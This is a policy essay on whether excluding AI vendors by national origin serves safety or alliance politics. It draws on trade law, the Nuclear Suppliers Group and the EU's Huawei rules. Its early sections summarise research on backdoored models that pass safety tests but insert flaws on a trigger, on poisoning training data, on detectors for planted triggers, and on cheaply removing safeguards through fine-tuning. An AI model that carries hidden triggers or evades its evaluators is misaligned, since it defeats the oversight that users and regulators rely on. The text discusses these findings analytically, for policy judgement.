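The best argument for excluding vendors by origin is that tests can miss what a hostile government would want to plant. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. They found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. They also argued, citing the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, that a government that waits for proof may find the product already in wide use. American carriers kept buying the two companies' equipment after an official warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

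Experiments support the technical part of this argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour survived the usual methods of safety training. In some of their experiments, training against the bad behaviour made the model better at recognising its trigger, so it behaved better in tests but still had the fault.

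Planting a trigger in a model may take only a few hundred documents. In an October 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added 250 harmful documents to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This was enough to make all of them print gibberish after a certain phrase. For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The researchers did not show that the same number of documents would work on much larger models or for more damaging behaviour.

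An evaluator could miss such a trigger because there can be too many possibilities to test. If the trigger is a string of eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and an evaluator who tried a million a day would need more than 570 years to get through them all. A larger benchmark of ordinary questions would hardly help, because ordinary questions don't contain the string.

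In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary requests. When the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted this on purpose, and suggested it could be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. A normal coding benchmark would have missed the increase because its tasks don't mention Tibet, but CrowdStrike found it by testing once it had guessed what to look for.

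Updates can also make an evaluation out of date. If a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it the day after it passes. The change may be harmless. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards between its launch and its return in July, so the launch test results no longer matched the product exactly. But a government could also order a change without the customer noticing.

### The same limit for every vendor

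American, French and South Korean models could also contain hidden triggers. *Sleeper Agents* describes triggers that researchers planted in an American company's models. An outsider could also poison a company's training data without its knowledge, by putting documents on websites that the company later scrapes. A government that excluded vendors because their models might contain hidden triggers would have to exclude every vendor.

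This reply is right about the tests but doesn't show that the risk is the same for every vendor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a Chinese developer has planted a trigger and a 0.2 per cent chance that a French one has. If its tests would find a planted trigger one time in twenty, a clean result lowers the first estimate to about 1.9 per cent and the second to about 0.19 per cent, so the Chinese model still looks ten times as risky. The ministry's decision therefore depends mostly on what it believed about the two governments before testing, and a ministry in Jakarta may reasonably start from different beliefs than one in Washington.

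Better methods could make the tests more informative. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built simple detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. On models in which the researchers had planted triggers, the detectors scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It isn't known whether they would work against a trigger that somebody else had planted and tried to hide. Because the detectors need access to a model's internals, an independent laboratory could try them on GLM-5.2 but would need the developer's help to try them on a closed American model. Chinese open-weight models are therefore easier to inspect in this way than most of their American competitors.

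### What running the weights locally changes

A ministry can avoid several of the risks by running an open-weight model on its own machines, because the developer then can't read the ministry's questions or quietly change the model. The ministry can also record a digital fingerprint of the files it tested and check later that it is still running the same ones. The centre tested its own copies of GLM-5.2 and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, so its findings are a better guide for a ministry that runs the model itself than for one that uses the service.

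A planted trigger would still be in the model's files. If the model works as an agent with internet access, it could also send data out of the building. The ministry can reduce that danger by disconnecting the model from the internet, limiting its tools and having people review any code it writes, though each of these measures makes the model less useful.

Local copies also make misuse harder to control, since anybody with the weights can remove the safeguards. The House committees estimate that doing so for one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Closed models share some of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own service for customising models. A ban also wouldn't protect a buyer from attackers who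 use Chinese models. The House committees report that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

Excluding models by origin is also difficult in practice, because the buyer has to know which models are Chinese. The House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models in America is hard to track, since companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Testers can evaluate a model without knowing its origin.

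Testing could therefore replace exclusion for many ordinary uses. A ministry that wants to translate tax forms could run GLM-5.2 on a server with no internet connection and check a sample of the translations. It would lose little if the model had a hidden fault. The case for exclusion is much stronger for an agent that can change settings on a power grid. One triggered failure could do great harm, no available test can rule it out, and a government may have good reason to think one country is more likely than another to want to cause one.

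## How an outside government can tell the two apart

The Indonesian or Brazilian government rarely learns exactly why the United States refused a vendor. It sees only who got access and the reasons officials publish. Suppose an AI club gives every vendor a safety test, and all the vendors that fail are Chinese. A safety club, which admits vendors based only on test results, would then admit the same companies as an alignment club, which admits them based only on allegiance, so an outside government couldn't tell from the membership list which kind of club it was.

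| | Friendly vendor | Chinese vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the test | Both clubs admit it | The safety club admits it; the alignment club refuses it |
| Fails the test | The safety club refuses it; the alignment club admits it | Both clubs refuse it |

A club that admits vendors on safety and a club that admits them on alignment make different decisions only when a Chinese vendor passes the safety tests or a friendly vendor fails them, so these are the cases to look for. Suppose 12 of 13 friendly vendors pass, and one of seven Chinese vendors does. If a club admits every friendly vendor and no Chinese ones, its officials can truthfully say that 18 of their 20 decisions match the test results, even though they made every decision by nationality.

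Real vendors are often hard to place in the table. The US government's published evaluations have no pass mark, so nobody can say whether GLM-5.2 passed or failed. Whoever writes the test can also move vendors from one row to the other, for example by asking only about Chinese propaganda.

An outside government can sometimes gather evidence itself. It could pay an independent laboratory to test a Chinese model and ask the club's officials what result they would accept. A refusal could still be about safety, because tests can miss a hidden trigger. But if officials can't name any evidence that would change their answer, they probably aren't basing it much on the model's measured behaviour.

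A change of ownership can also help distinguish the two conditions. If a Chinese developer sells itself to Singaporean investors and moves to Singapore without retraining its model, the model's test results stay the same. If a club that had excluded the developer then lets it in, the club was not judging the model's behaviour alone. Its officials could still reply that the company is now harder for Beijing to command, which is a security reason.

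### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence. It requires estimating how likely the evidence would be under each possible explanation. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

A government starts out thinking that a club is equally likely to have a safety motive or an alignment motive. The club then bans Chinese vendors without testing them. A club with a safety motive might do this 30 per cent of the time, because it doesn't trust tests to find hidden faults. A club with an alignment motive would do it 95 per cent of the time. Later the club puts a costly restriction on a friendly state. The chance of this is 50 per cent if its motive is safety and 10 per cent if its motive is alignment.

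| | Safety motive | Alignment motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of an untested ban | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Belief after the ban | 24% | 76% |
| Probability of a burden on a friendly state | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Belief after both | 61% | 39% |

For the first update, the government multiplies each starting belief by the probability beside it, which gives 0.15 for safety (0.50 × 0.30) and 0.475 for alignment (0.50 × 0.95). Its new belief in safety is 0.15 divided by the sum of the two, or 24 per cent. The government then repeats the calculation with the new beliefs and the second piece of evidence. The burden on a friendly state is stronger evidence than the ban because it is five times as likely under one motive as under the other, while the ban is only about three times as likely.

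The result also depends on how likely the government thought a safety motive was beforehand, as it does with tests for hidden triggers. A government that initially put the probability at 20 per cent would raise it to 28 per cent, and one that put it at 80 per cent would raise it to 86 per cent.

The calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, but they may not be. Washington's listing of Singapore in November looks like a burden on a friendly state, but its purpose was to stop chips from reaching China, so a government that cared only about allegiance might have done the same. If the probability that such a government would impose the burden is 0.40 instead of 0.10, the estimated probability of a safety motive falls from 61 per cent to 28 per cent.

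The result is weaker still if the club may have both motives. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". Suppose the government considers three possibilities, a pure safety motive, a pure alignment motive and a mixture of the two, and starts by giving each an equal chance. A club with both motives might ban Chinese vendors 90 per cent of the time and burden a friendly state 45 per cent of the time. Given the evidence, the probability is then 23 per cent for a pure safety motive, 15 per cent for a pure alignment motive and 62 per cent for a mixture.

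There may also be a motive that the government hasn't considered. For example, the refusal to exempt G7 allies from the June order probably came from a wish to keep technology at home.

### How trade law tests a safety rule

Trade lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because governments can present protection for their own industries as concern for health, animals or national security. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, which hear disputes between member states, can compare a measure's stated aim with how it treats different countries, without having to prove officials' hidden motives.

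The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory rules about product characteristics. Article 2.1 requires a government to treat imports no less favourably than similar products made at home or in any other country. Article 2.2 forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. Legitimate aims include human health and safety, and national security.

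A rule can affect one country most without naming it. Mexico challenged US conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", which bore heavily on the fishing method that Mexican boats used. The WTO Appellate Body examined whether the rules were even-handed, and in particular whether their distinctions matched the risks to dolphins from different fishing methods in different parts of the ocean. The United States lost on this point in 2012 and 2015, then changed its rules and won in 2018.

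A government could demand extra tests of AI products from China if it could show that the risk was higher there, for instance because the state can secretly order a developer to alter an update. It would then have to demand the same tests of products from any other country whose government has that power, because a rule that named only China would be hard to defend as a safety condition.

Matching a rule to a risk is hard when experts disagree about the risk. *Reconciling regulatory space with external accountability through WTO adjudication* argues that the WTO's Appellate Body at first demanded too little accountability from the United States in a dispute over tuna, and later demanded too much by not deferring to the American risk assessment when the science was uncertain. Experts would disagree in the same way about hidden triggers in AI models, because no laboratory can yet say how common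 they are.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, allows governments to break its rules for certain reasons. Article XX lists general exceptions, including measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government that relies on one of these exceptions must also show that it isn't discriminating arbitrarily between countries where conditions are the same, or disguising a trade restriction.

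Brazil failed this second requirement in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres collect rainwater in which mosquitoes breed, and the Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary for public health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, whose tyres posed the same risk. In the table's terms, these were friendly vendors that failed the test. Brazil had created the exemption after losing a case before a Mercosur tribunal, so it may not have wanted to favour anyone, but it still lost because the exemption had nothing to do with health.

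### Imports, exports and services

These rules work best for products entering a country. The law is less useful for most of the American access regimes, which control what leaves the United States or who may use a service from abroad.

| What the government controls | Example | Main WTO rules | Protection against unequal treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products coming in | Indonesia requires the model in an imported hospital robot to resist hijacking | TBT and GATT | Strong |
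| Goods going out | The United States requires a licence to ship chips to Malaysia | GATT | Strong on paper, mostly untested for security controls |
| Use of a model over the internet | The United States stops a developer from serving customers abroad | General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) | Weak for customers |

Article I of GATT requires a government to give exports to every member the same advantages, and Article XI forbids most export bans and quotas. A licence rule that treats China worse than France appears to violate Article I. But Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found no case in which a panel had decided whether a security-based export control violates that article.

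GATS mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell services in a country, not foreign customers who want to buy them from it. Canada would therefore have a weak claim if an American order cut its companies off from an American model. WTO members have also never settled whether downloaded software counts as a good or a service, so the status of model weights is unclear.

If a nonaligned government has promised Washington to keep Chinese AI equipment out of its market, China could bring a complaint against that government instead of the United States. The risk is smaller if the promise covers only equipment the government buys for its own use, because GATT exempts such purchases from its main rule on equal treatment.

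### The security exception

Article XXI of GATT contains a separate exception for security. It allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- action relating to nuclear materials
- action relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
- action in time of war or another emergency in international relations

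Unlike Article XX, the security exception in GATT Article XXI has no separate bar on arbitrary discrimination. GATS has a similar exception that covers services for a military establishment, which could matter for rented computing power.

Governments disagreed for decades about whether anyone could review a claim under Article XXI. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the first WTO ruling on the question, *Russia – Traffic in Transit* of April 2019. Russia had restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and argued that the panel had no power to examine its reasons.

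The panel disagreed. It held that a government may decide what is necessary for its security, but a panel can check whether one of the three situations exists. It drew partly on the treaty's drafting history. In 1947 the American delegate had warned that an exception for anything related to security would "permit anything under the sun", and that countries might use it for commercial purposes.

A second panel, in a 2020 dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, turned this approach into four questions:

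1. Is there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the government act during it?
3. Has the government described its security interests clearly enough for a panel to look for a link?
4. Is the measure so remote from the emergency that it is implausible as protection for those interests?

Russia won because it was in an armed conflict with Ukraine and the restrictions affected their shared border. The panel added that the less an emergency resembles war, the more detail a government must give about its security interests. It also warned governments against presenting ordinary trade interests as essential security interests.

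The Saudi case shows that even a lenient test can distinguish between two measures by the same government. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, citing terrorism. A Qatari broadcaster could not find Saudi lawyers to defend its copyrights, and the authorities did not prosecute a pirate channel that was showing its programmes. The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qataris could plausibly be part of ending all contact with Qatar. It rejected the same justification for the failure to prosecute, because officials could have prosecuted the pirate without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries, such as the Premier League.

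An outside government can apply the same test to an AI rule by asking which parts the stated threat explains. Fear of Chinese military access explains checking who rents the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but it doesn't readily explain the import restrictions that Washington has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion.

The United States lost twice under this approach in December 2022. It had required goods made in Hong Kong to carry the label "China", citing Beijing's treatment of the territory. The panel found that the situation was not an emergency in international relations, according to the case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*. The United States had also imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium on national security grounds, and panels rejected that defence in four cases, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

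China brought one of the steel cases, but Norway and Turkey, both NATO members, brought two others. This is another reason to be careful with the Bayesian example, because a government may burden its allies to protect its own industry, not only to keep people safe.

### Why governments prefer to say "security"

A government that defends a measure as ordinary safety regulation has to show that the measure treats countries even-handedly and that a milder one would not be enough. If the government can use the security exception, it decides for itself what is necessary, and its reasons need only be plausible. Officials therefore have an incentive to describe safety or commercial rules as security measures.

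China's limits on rare-earth exports show the risk of defending restrictions on grounds other than security. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the limits in 2012. China defended them as conservation and environmental protection, and lost in 2014. Rare earths also have military uses, but, as Jaffe notes, the security exception played no part in the dispute. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other materials with potential military uses, in retaliation for American chip controls.

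The United States uses the security label broadly too. In April 2025 it defended a 10 per cent tariff on nearly all imports, and higher rates for particular countries, on national security grounds, according to Inside Trade's *U.S. accepts China's request for WTO talks on 'reciprocal' duties* (2025). The same justification would cover imports of coffee and shoes as well as advanced weapons.

Losing a case also has few consequences at present. The Appellate Body hasn't had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government can stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing against it. The United States appealed against both the steel and the Hong Kong rulings, according to Terra Daily's *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*. Saudi Arabia did the same before it settled with Qatar. In September 2026, Washington blocked the process of filling the vacancies for the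 hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Law360 also reported that a meeting of the WTO's General Council the next month ended without decisions on reform.

The word "security" is therefore weak evidence that a measure serves security, because a government with commercial or political aims has almost as much reason to use it. A government that defends a rule as safety regulation gives better evidence of its purpose, since it accepts a harder test. It is less reliable to infer that a government choosing the security exception lacks a good safety case, because its lawyers may just prefer the easier argument.

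Other trade agreements make the label even easier to use. Weiler and colleagues cite the security clause of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which does not list the situations in which a government may invoke it, so a panel has very little to check. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose members include China and most of South-East Asia, adds the protection of critical infrastructure to the usual list. Under that agreement, Malaysia could probably defend a ban on Chinese AI in its power grid more easily than a ban on Chinese translation software.

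### China's complaint about chip controls

China took the American chip controls to the WTO in December 2022, two months after the United States introduced its main restrictions. The case would be the most direct test of whether the controls count as security measures, but Jaffe writes that by 2026 it had not gone beyond consultations, the talks that must come before a panel can hear it. China expanded its complaint three times, most recently, according to Jaffe, in January 2025, nearly two years before the rule on rented computing power.

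China makes three main arguments:

- The United States treats exports to China worse than exports to other members. For instance, officials presume that they will refuse a licence for China but approve one for some other countries.
- The American control list is too broad. China counts about 2,800 items on it, compared with about 1,800 under the international agreements it recognises.
- The controls protect America's technological lead. China cites the American export-control statute, whose statement of policy includes keeping the country's leadership in science and technology.

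The third argument has some force because the statute states that aim openly. But it doesn't show that the security aim is false, since a government can want both to keep advanced chips from an army and to keep its own companies ahead. Under the plausibility test, a real link to security could be enough even if officials also had commercial reasons.

The United States agreed to talk, but replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review or resolve. A precedent from 1949 helps its case. Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against Eastern Europe, and objected that almost anything could add to a country's "war potential". GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia in favour. They relied on the security exception and never decided whether the licences broke the rule on equal treatment.

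Jaffe considers the overall outcome a close call. He expects the United States to have trouble proving an emergency, given its losses in 2022, and thinks it would do better to argue that the chips could supply a military establishment. No panel has ruled on that part of Article XXI. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose work Jaffe draws on, has proposed that a panel consider how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the country restricting it is involved in military tension.

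A nonaligned government can ask these questions without waiting for a panel. Suppose Washington refuses a licence for a data centre to rent 900 advanced chips to a Chinese military laboratory. Security easily explains that refusal. If Washington refuses a licence for a Chinese drug company with no known military ties, whether security explains the refusal depends on how likely the company is to pass computing power to the army. The nonaligned government could ask for the reasons in both cases and compare them.

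China may have its own reasons for not asking for a panel. The United States could appeal a loss indefinitely, and an American victory might encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. A strict ruling could also make it harder for China to defend its own export restrictions as security measures. These are guesses, since the complaint doesn't explain the delay.

### When the evidence is secret

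Governments have good reason to resist close review because the evidence may be secret. American officials might know from an informant that a Singaporean company is passing chips to the Chinese army. Proving this in public could expose the informant and show smugglers how to avoid detection. A panel would also have to share much of the evidence with the complaining government, in this example China. For these reasons, Article XXI says that no government has to disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

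The *Russia – Traffic in Transit* panel reviewed a case without seeing secret information. Russia wouldn't describe its emergency directly and instead posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border. The panel relied on public evidence, including a United Nations resolution that recognised the armed conflict. This worked because the conflict was public knowledge. It would work less well for a suspected backdoor in an AI model, which might leave no public evidence.

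Officials may need to keep some evidence secret, so a nonaligned government shouldn't treat their silence as proof that the security concern is a pretext. But officials with no evidence could also claim that it is secret, so the claim alone should hardly change the government's estimate of whether the concern is real. The government can learn more from decisions it can observe. If Washington restricts two countries with similar diversion records and lifts the restriction only for the one that removes Huawei equipment, it probably wanted allegiance, unless the equipment created a separate risk. If Washington lifts both restrictions after inspectors account for the chips, security is the better explanation. The government can also check how many of the same officials' earlier warnings were confirmed by later evidence.

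## What blurred conditions do to the legitimacy of a club

A government that cannot tell why a club refuses a vendor must still decide whether to accept the club's rules. Its decision depends partly on legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to set rules. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane pointed out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that this belief can be mistaken. Outsiders could therefore see little legitimacy in a club that has an excellent moral case.

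Legitimacy is hard to observe because governments also follow rules out of fear of punishment or self-interest, two motives that Ian Hurd (1999) separates from legitimacy in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*. Suppose Malaysian officials search a data centre for smuggled chips at Washington's request. They may fear import restrictions, want to buy more chips, or think the United States is entitled to ask. The search looks the same in each case. The difference would appear only if the threat and the reward went away, because officials who thought the United States was entitled to ask would probably keep searching.

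How much legitimacy a club needs depends on whom it wants to bind. Few people call NATO illegitimate for not admitting Russia, because NATO claims authority only over its own members. An AI club that openly called itself an alliance against China would be claiming similarly limited authority. Blurring safety and alignment conditions does the most harm to a club's legitimacy when the club asks outsiders to follow its rules on the grounds that they make AI safer for everyone.

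### Participation, procedure and results

Blurred conditions could damage three sources of a club's legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two, which are people taking part in decisions and having their problems solved. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open and accountable.

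Participation suffers because a state cannot agree to a purpose it doesn't know about. Suppose Kenya joins a club to share the results of model tests, and votes on which dangerous capabilities to test for. Two years later the club tells its members to remove Chinese equipment from government data centres. Kenya helped choose the tests but never agreed to take a side. Blurring also affects who helps write the tests. If allegiance decides membership, Chinese experts have no say in a standard that the club wants Chinese developers to meet.

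In a fair procedure, officials normally treat similar cases alike, give reasons and hear appeals. They can do all of this with a published safety test, but it is much harder when they reject, for example, a Brazilian cloud company because it isn't "trusted". The company doesn't know whether to improve its access logs or replace a supplier, and an appeal is of little use if the company can't tell what it has to disprove.

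Blurred conditions can also lead to worse results. Officials who judge safety by nationality may check vendors from friendly countries too lightly, even though American models differ greatly in how well they resist hijacking. Outsiders may also start to ignore true warnings. If the American testing centre found a dangerous backdoor in a Chinese model, a ministry that had heard years of sales talk about "trusted" American AI might not believe the finding.

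Some evidence supports the theory. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, used surveys and found that both procedure and performance affected citizens' views of established international organisations. But a trade minister deciding whether to accept an American chip agreement has different information and much more at stake than those citizens.

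### The nuclear suppliers' exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of states that export nuclear material and equipment. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, first met in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. India had made the plutonium for the device in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The suppliers met in secret and wrote their rules without the buyers.

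Since 1992 the group's main rule has been that any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear powers must let international inspectors into all its nuclear facilities. This is a security condition, which a buyer can meet through its conduct, regardless of its alliances.

Excluded states complained long before India got special treatment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 states, has repeatedly objected at treaty conferences to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. It wants all states to negotiate export controls together. The complaint is mainly about participation, because even a state that had kept all its commitments had no vote on what it could buy.

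In September 2008 the group exempted India from the inspection rule after heavy American lobbying. India had never signed the treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998. In return it promised to open its civilian plants to inspectors, continue its moratorium on tests and keep enrichment technology from spreading. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms before giving way.

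India's conduct offered a reasonable defence of the exemption. Its export record was much better than that of Pakistan, whose best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, supported the deal. A general rule about export records might have let India in and kept Pakistan out. Instead, members wrote an exception for one named country when Washington wanted India as a partner against a rising China. The decision therefore looked like a favour, even though members could have justified it with a test, and Pakistan, which asked for the same treatment, had no published standard to meet.

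The consequences of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exception for India are harder to establish. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, complaining that the exception would let India build up its stockpile. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, and argued that a deal made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. The exception gave both governments a better argument, but Pakistan already feared India's arsenal and China was already Pakistan's ally, so they might have done the same without it.

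When India applied to join the group in 2016, Chinese officials objected, citing the neutral rule that members had to have signed the treaty. An outsider could not tell whether they were protecting the treaty or keeping out a rival.

The group survived all this, and Iceland, Mexico and Serbia joined after 2008. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all run nuclear programmes outside full inspection, had joined in the 1990s. This record counts against the view that a visible double standard destroys a club. However, members get easier nuclear trade and a vote on the rules, so joining doesn't prove that these governments thought the group was fair.

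### Huawei and Europe's "non-technical" criteria

The dispute over 5G, the mobile networks that most countries began building around 2019, is closer to the AI case because it concerned Chinese vendors from the start. In 2019 EU governments published a joint risk assessment in which they proposed to judge suppliers partly on non-technical grounds. Their main questions differ in who could change the answer:

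| Question about a supplier | Who could change the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Are its products and security practices good? | The supplier |
| Can it keep up deliveries? | Mostly the supplier |
| Does it have close links to its home government? | Its owners and that government |
| Does its home country lack democratic and legal checks? | Only that government |

The last two questions lead to geopolitical alignment conditions, because a company can't change Chinese law. They are still sensible, because a government that courts can't restrain can more easily force a supplier to help it spy. They are also general enough for officials to ask about an American vendor. In January 2020 the EU turned the assessment into a "toolbox" of recommended measures, which governments could ignore.

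The United States was more explicit about its target. In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded the Clean Network from phone networks to apps, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables, describing it as protection from "malign actors, such as the Chinese Communist Party". American officials also said that the programme was based on international standards of digital trust. They were therefore claiming to apply a general standard while naming the country that failed it. By the end of the first Trump administration they counted about 60 countries as members, including 26 of the 27 in the EU.

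The record of action in Europe is much weaker. Only 11 EU states had taken concrete measures against Huawei and ZTE by February 2024, and 13 by January 2026, according to a Euronews count cited in The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on, and prepares to make it stick* (2026). At least half of the EU members that Washington had counted as "clean" in 2020 had therefore still not taken such measures more than five years later. Signing up to a club's principles is poor evidence that a government accepts the club's authority.

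The low number is weak evidence about legitimacy, though, because governments also had financial reasons not to act. Replacing equipment is expensive, and in late 2024 Huawei's was in roughly 60 per cent of German 5G sites. Governments also risk retaliation. The Next Web also reports that the Swedish company Ericsson's revenue in China fell by 46 per cent in the year after Sweden banned the Chinese vendors. A German minister could think the criteria fair and still decide not to apply them because of the expense.

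### The EU's attempt to make exclusion compulsory

On 20 January 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, presented a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make restrictions on suppliers compulsory across 18 sectors, from energy and water to medical devices and cloud computing. "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," she said, as De La Feld (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure*. Spain had given Huawei a contract the previous summer despite the Commission's advice.

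Under the draft, the Commission could designate a whole country as a cybersecurity concern. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* gives three examples of possible grounds:

- laws or practices that make companies report software flaws early to the country's authorities
- a lack of effective judicial or democratic oversight
- credible signs of cyberattacks by groups operating from the country

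Officials would then generally classify the country's suppliers as high-risk, including suppliers elsewhere that its companies or citizens control, according to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that designation would automatically shut such suppliers out of EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove these suppliers' parts from key equipment.

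The grounds concern a government's conduct, so Huawei can't satisfy them by behaving well. They could also apply to more countries than intended. The EU's own Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and American intelligence agencies carry out cyber operations abroad. An even-handed official would have to explain in public why these cases are different, and there are good reasons to give, such as the independence of European courts.

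EU governments objected to the draft because they wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers and a proper role in the decisions, according to a May 2026 progress report by the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Several asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to pass such a law. By July many were asking for more national control over which countries and suppliers are designated, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*.

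The law firm CMS goes further in *Building on shaky foundations*, calling the country criteria "expressly geopolitical" and arguing that the draft gives the Commission broad discretion under vague terms, with weak review by courts. It also expects buyers to avoid suppliers that might later be listed. A hospital might therefore drop a Chinese supplier before any official had examined its products or given it a chance to respond.

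An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested what a fairer procedure would involve. The authorities had refused to let the Estonian operator Elisa use Huawei equipment because they considered Huawei high-risk. In a non-binding opinion in March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded that governments may exclude equipment because of who made it, and may treat foreign manufacturers differently from European ones. But they must assess the particular use of the equipment rather than act on "a general suspicion", and a court must be able to review whether the restriction is proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026).

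CMS reads the opinion as requiring officials to trace the risk from the foreign state to the manufacturer and then to the specific hardware or software. For Huawei, they would have to show how Beijing could pressure the company, and then what the company could do through the equipment in question. The case is likely to be stronger for software at the core of a network, which handles everybody's traffic, than for a passive antenna.

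At the end of November 2026, EU governments reportedly dropped a planned power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) cites Politico's report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They intend to assess individual companies instead, and would keep the power to ban or remove equipment. Huawei could still face restrictions, according to *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

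The law isn't final, because the Parliament has an equal say. The removal deadline is also in dispute. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that the Parliament wanted to cut it to two years, while Spain wanted four.

Assessing companies one by one is closer to what Ćapeta described, and it lets a supplier respond to the case against it. The reported reason for this approach was fear of China, so it doesn't prove that EU governments had come to see country lists as unfair. If the eventual list contains only Chinese companies, outsiders will still have to ask whether a risky supplier from a friendly country was left off.

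### The case for mixing safety with security

Members of a club may sincerely regard excluding a rival's vendors as part of safety. Markéta Gregorová, who is steering the cybersecurity law through the European Parliament, told a hearing in March 2026 that the EU should "decisively exclude high-risk suppliers". According to the summary in the EESC's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), she presented this as part of protecting citizens from both corporate misconduct and foreign threats. She belongs to the Czech Pirate Party, which campaigns for digital rights, so she is unlikely to be acting for the telecoms industry. To her, a network that a foreign intelligence service can switch off is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

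A safety rule may also need the support of people who care more about China than about safety. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. He has kept the core of Biden's chip controls, though with some licences for sales to China. The two policies differed in many ways, so this one comparison can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that in Washington a measure against a rival survives a change of government better than a measure about how AI systems behave. A club based only on safety might therefore be more legitimate but short-lived.

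Results could also win over people who disliked the procedure. If a club's inspections stopped a gang from getting a model that could shut down hospitals, a government that had no part in writing the inspection rules might come to accept them. The growth of the nuclear suppliers' club is consistent with this. But success is often invisible. If five years pass without a major AI attack, members can credit the club, but outsiders can just as easily credit better software or luck. A club that relies on results for its legitimacy therefore has to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check, which is difficult if the evidence is secret.

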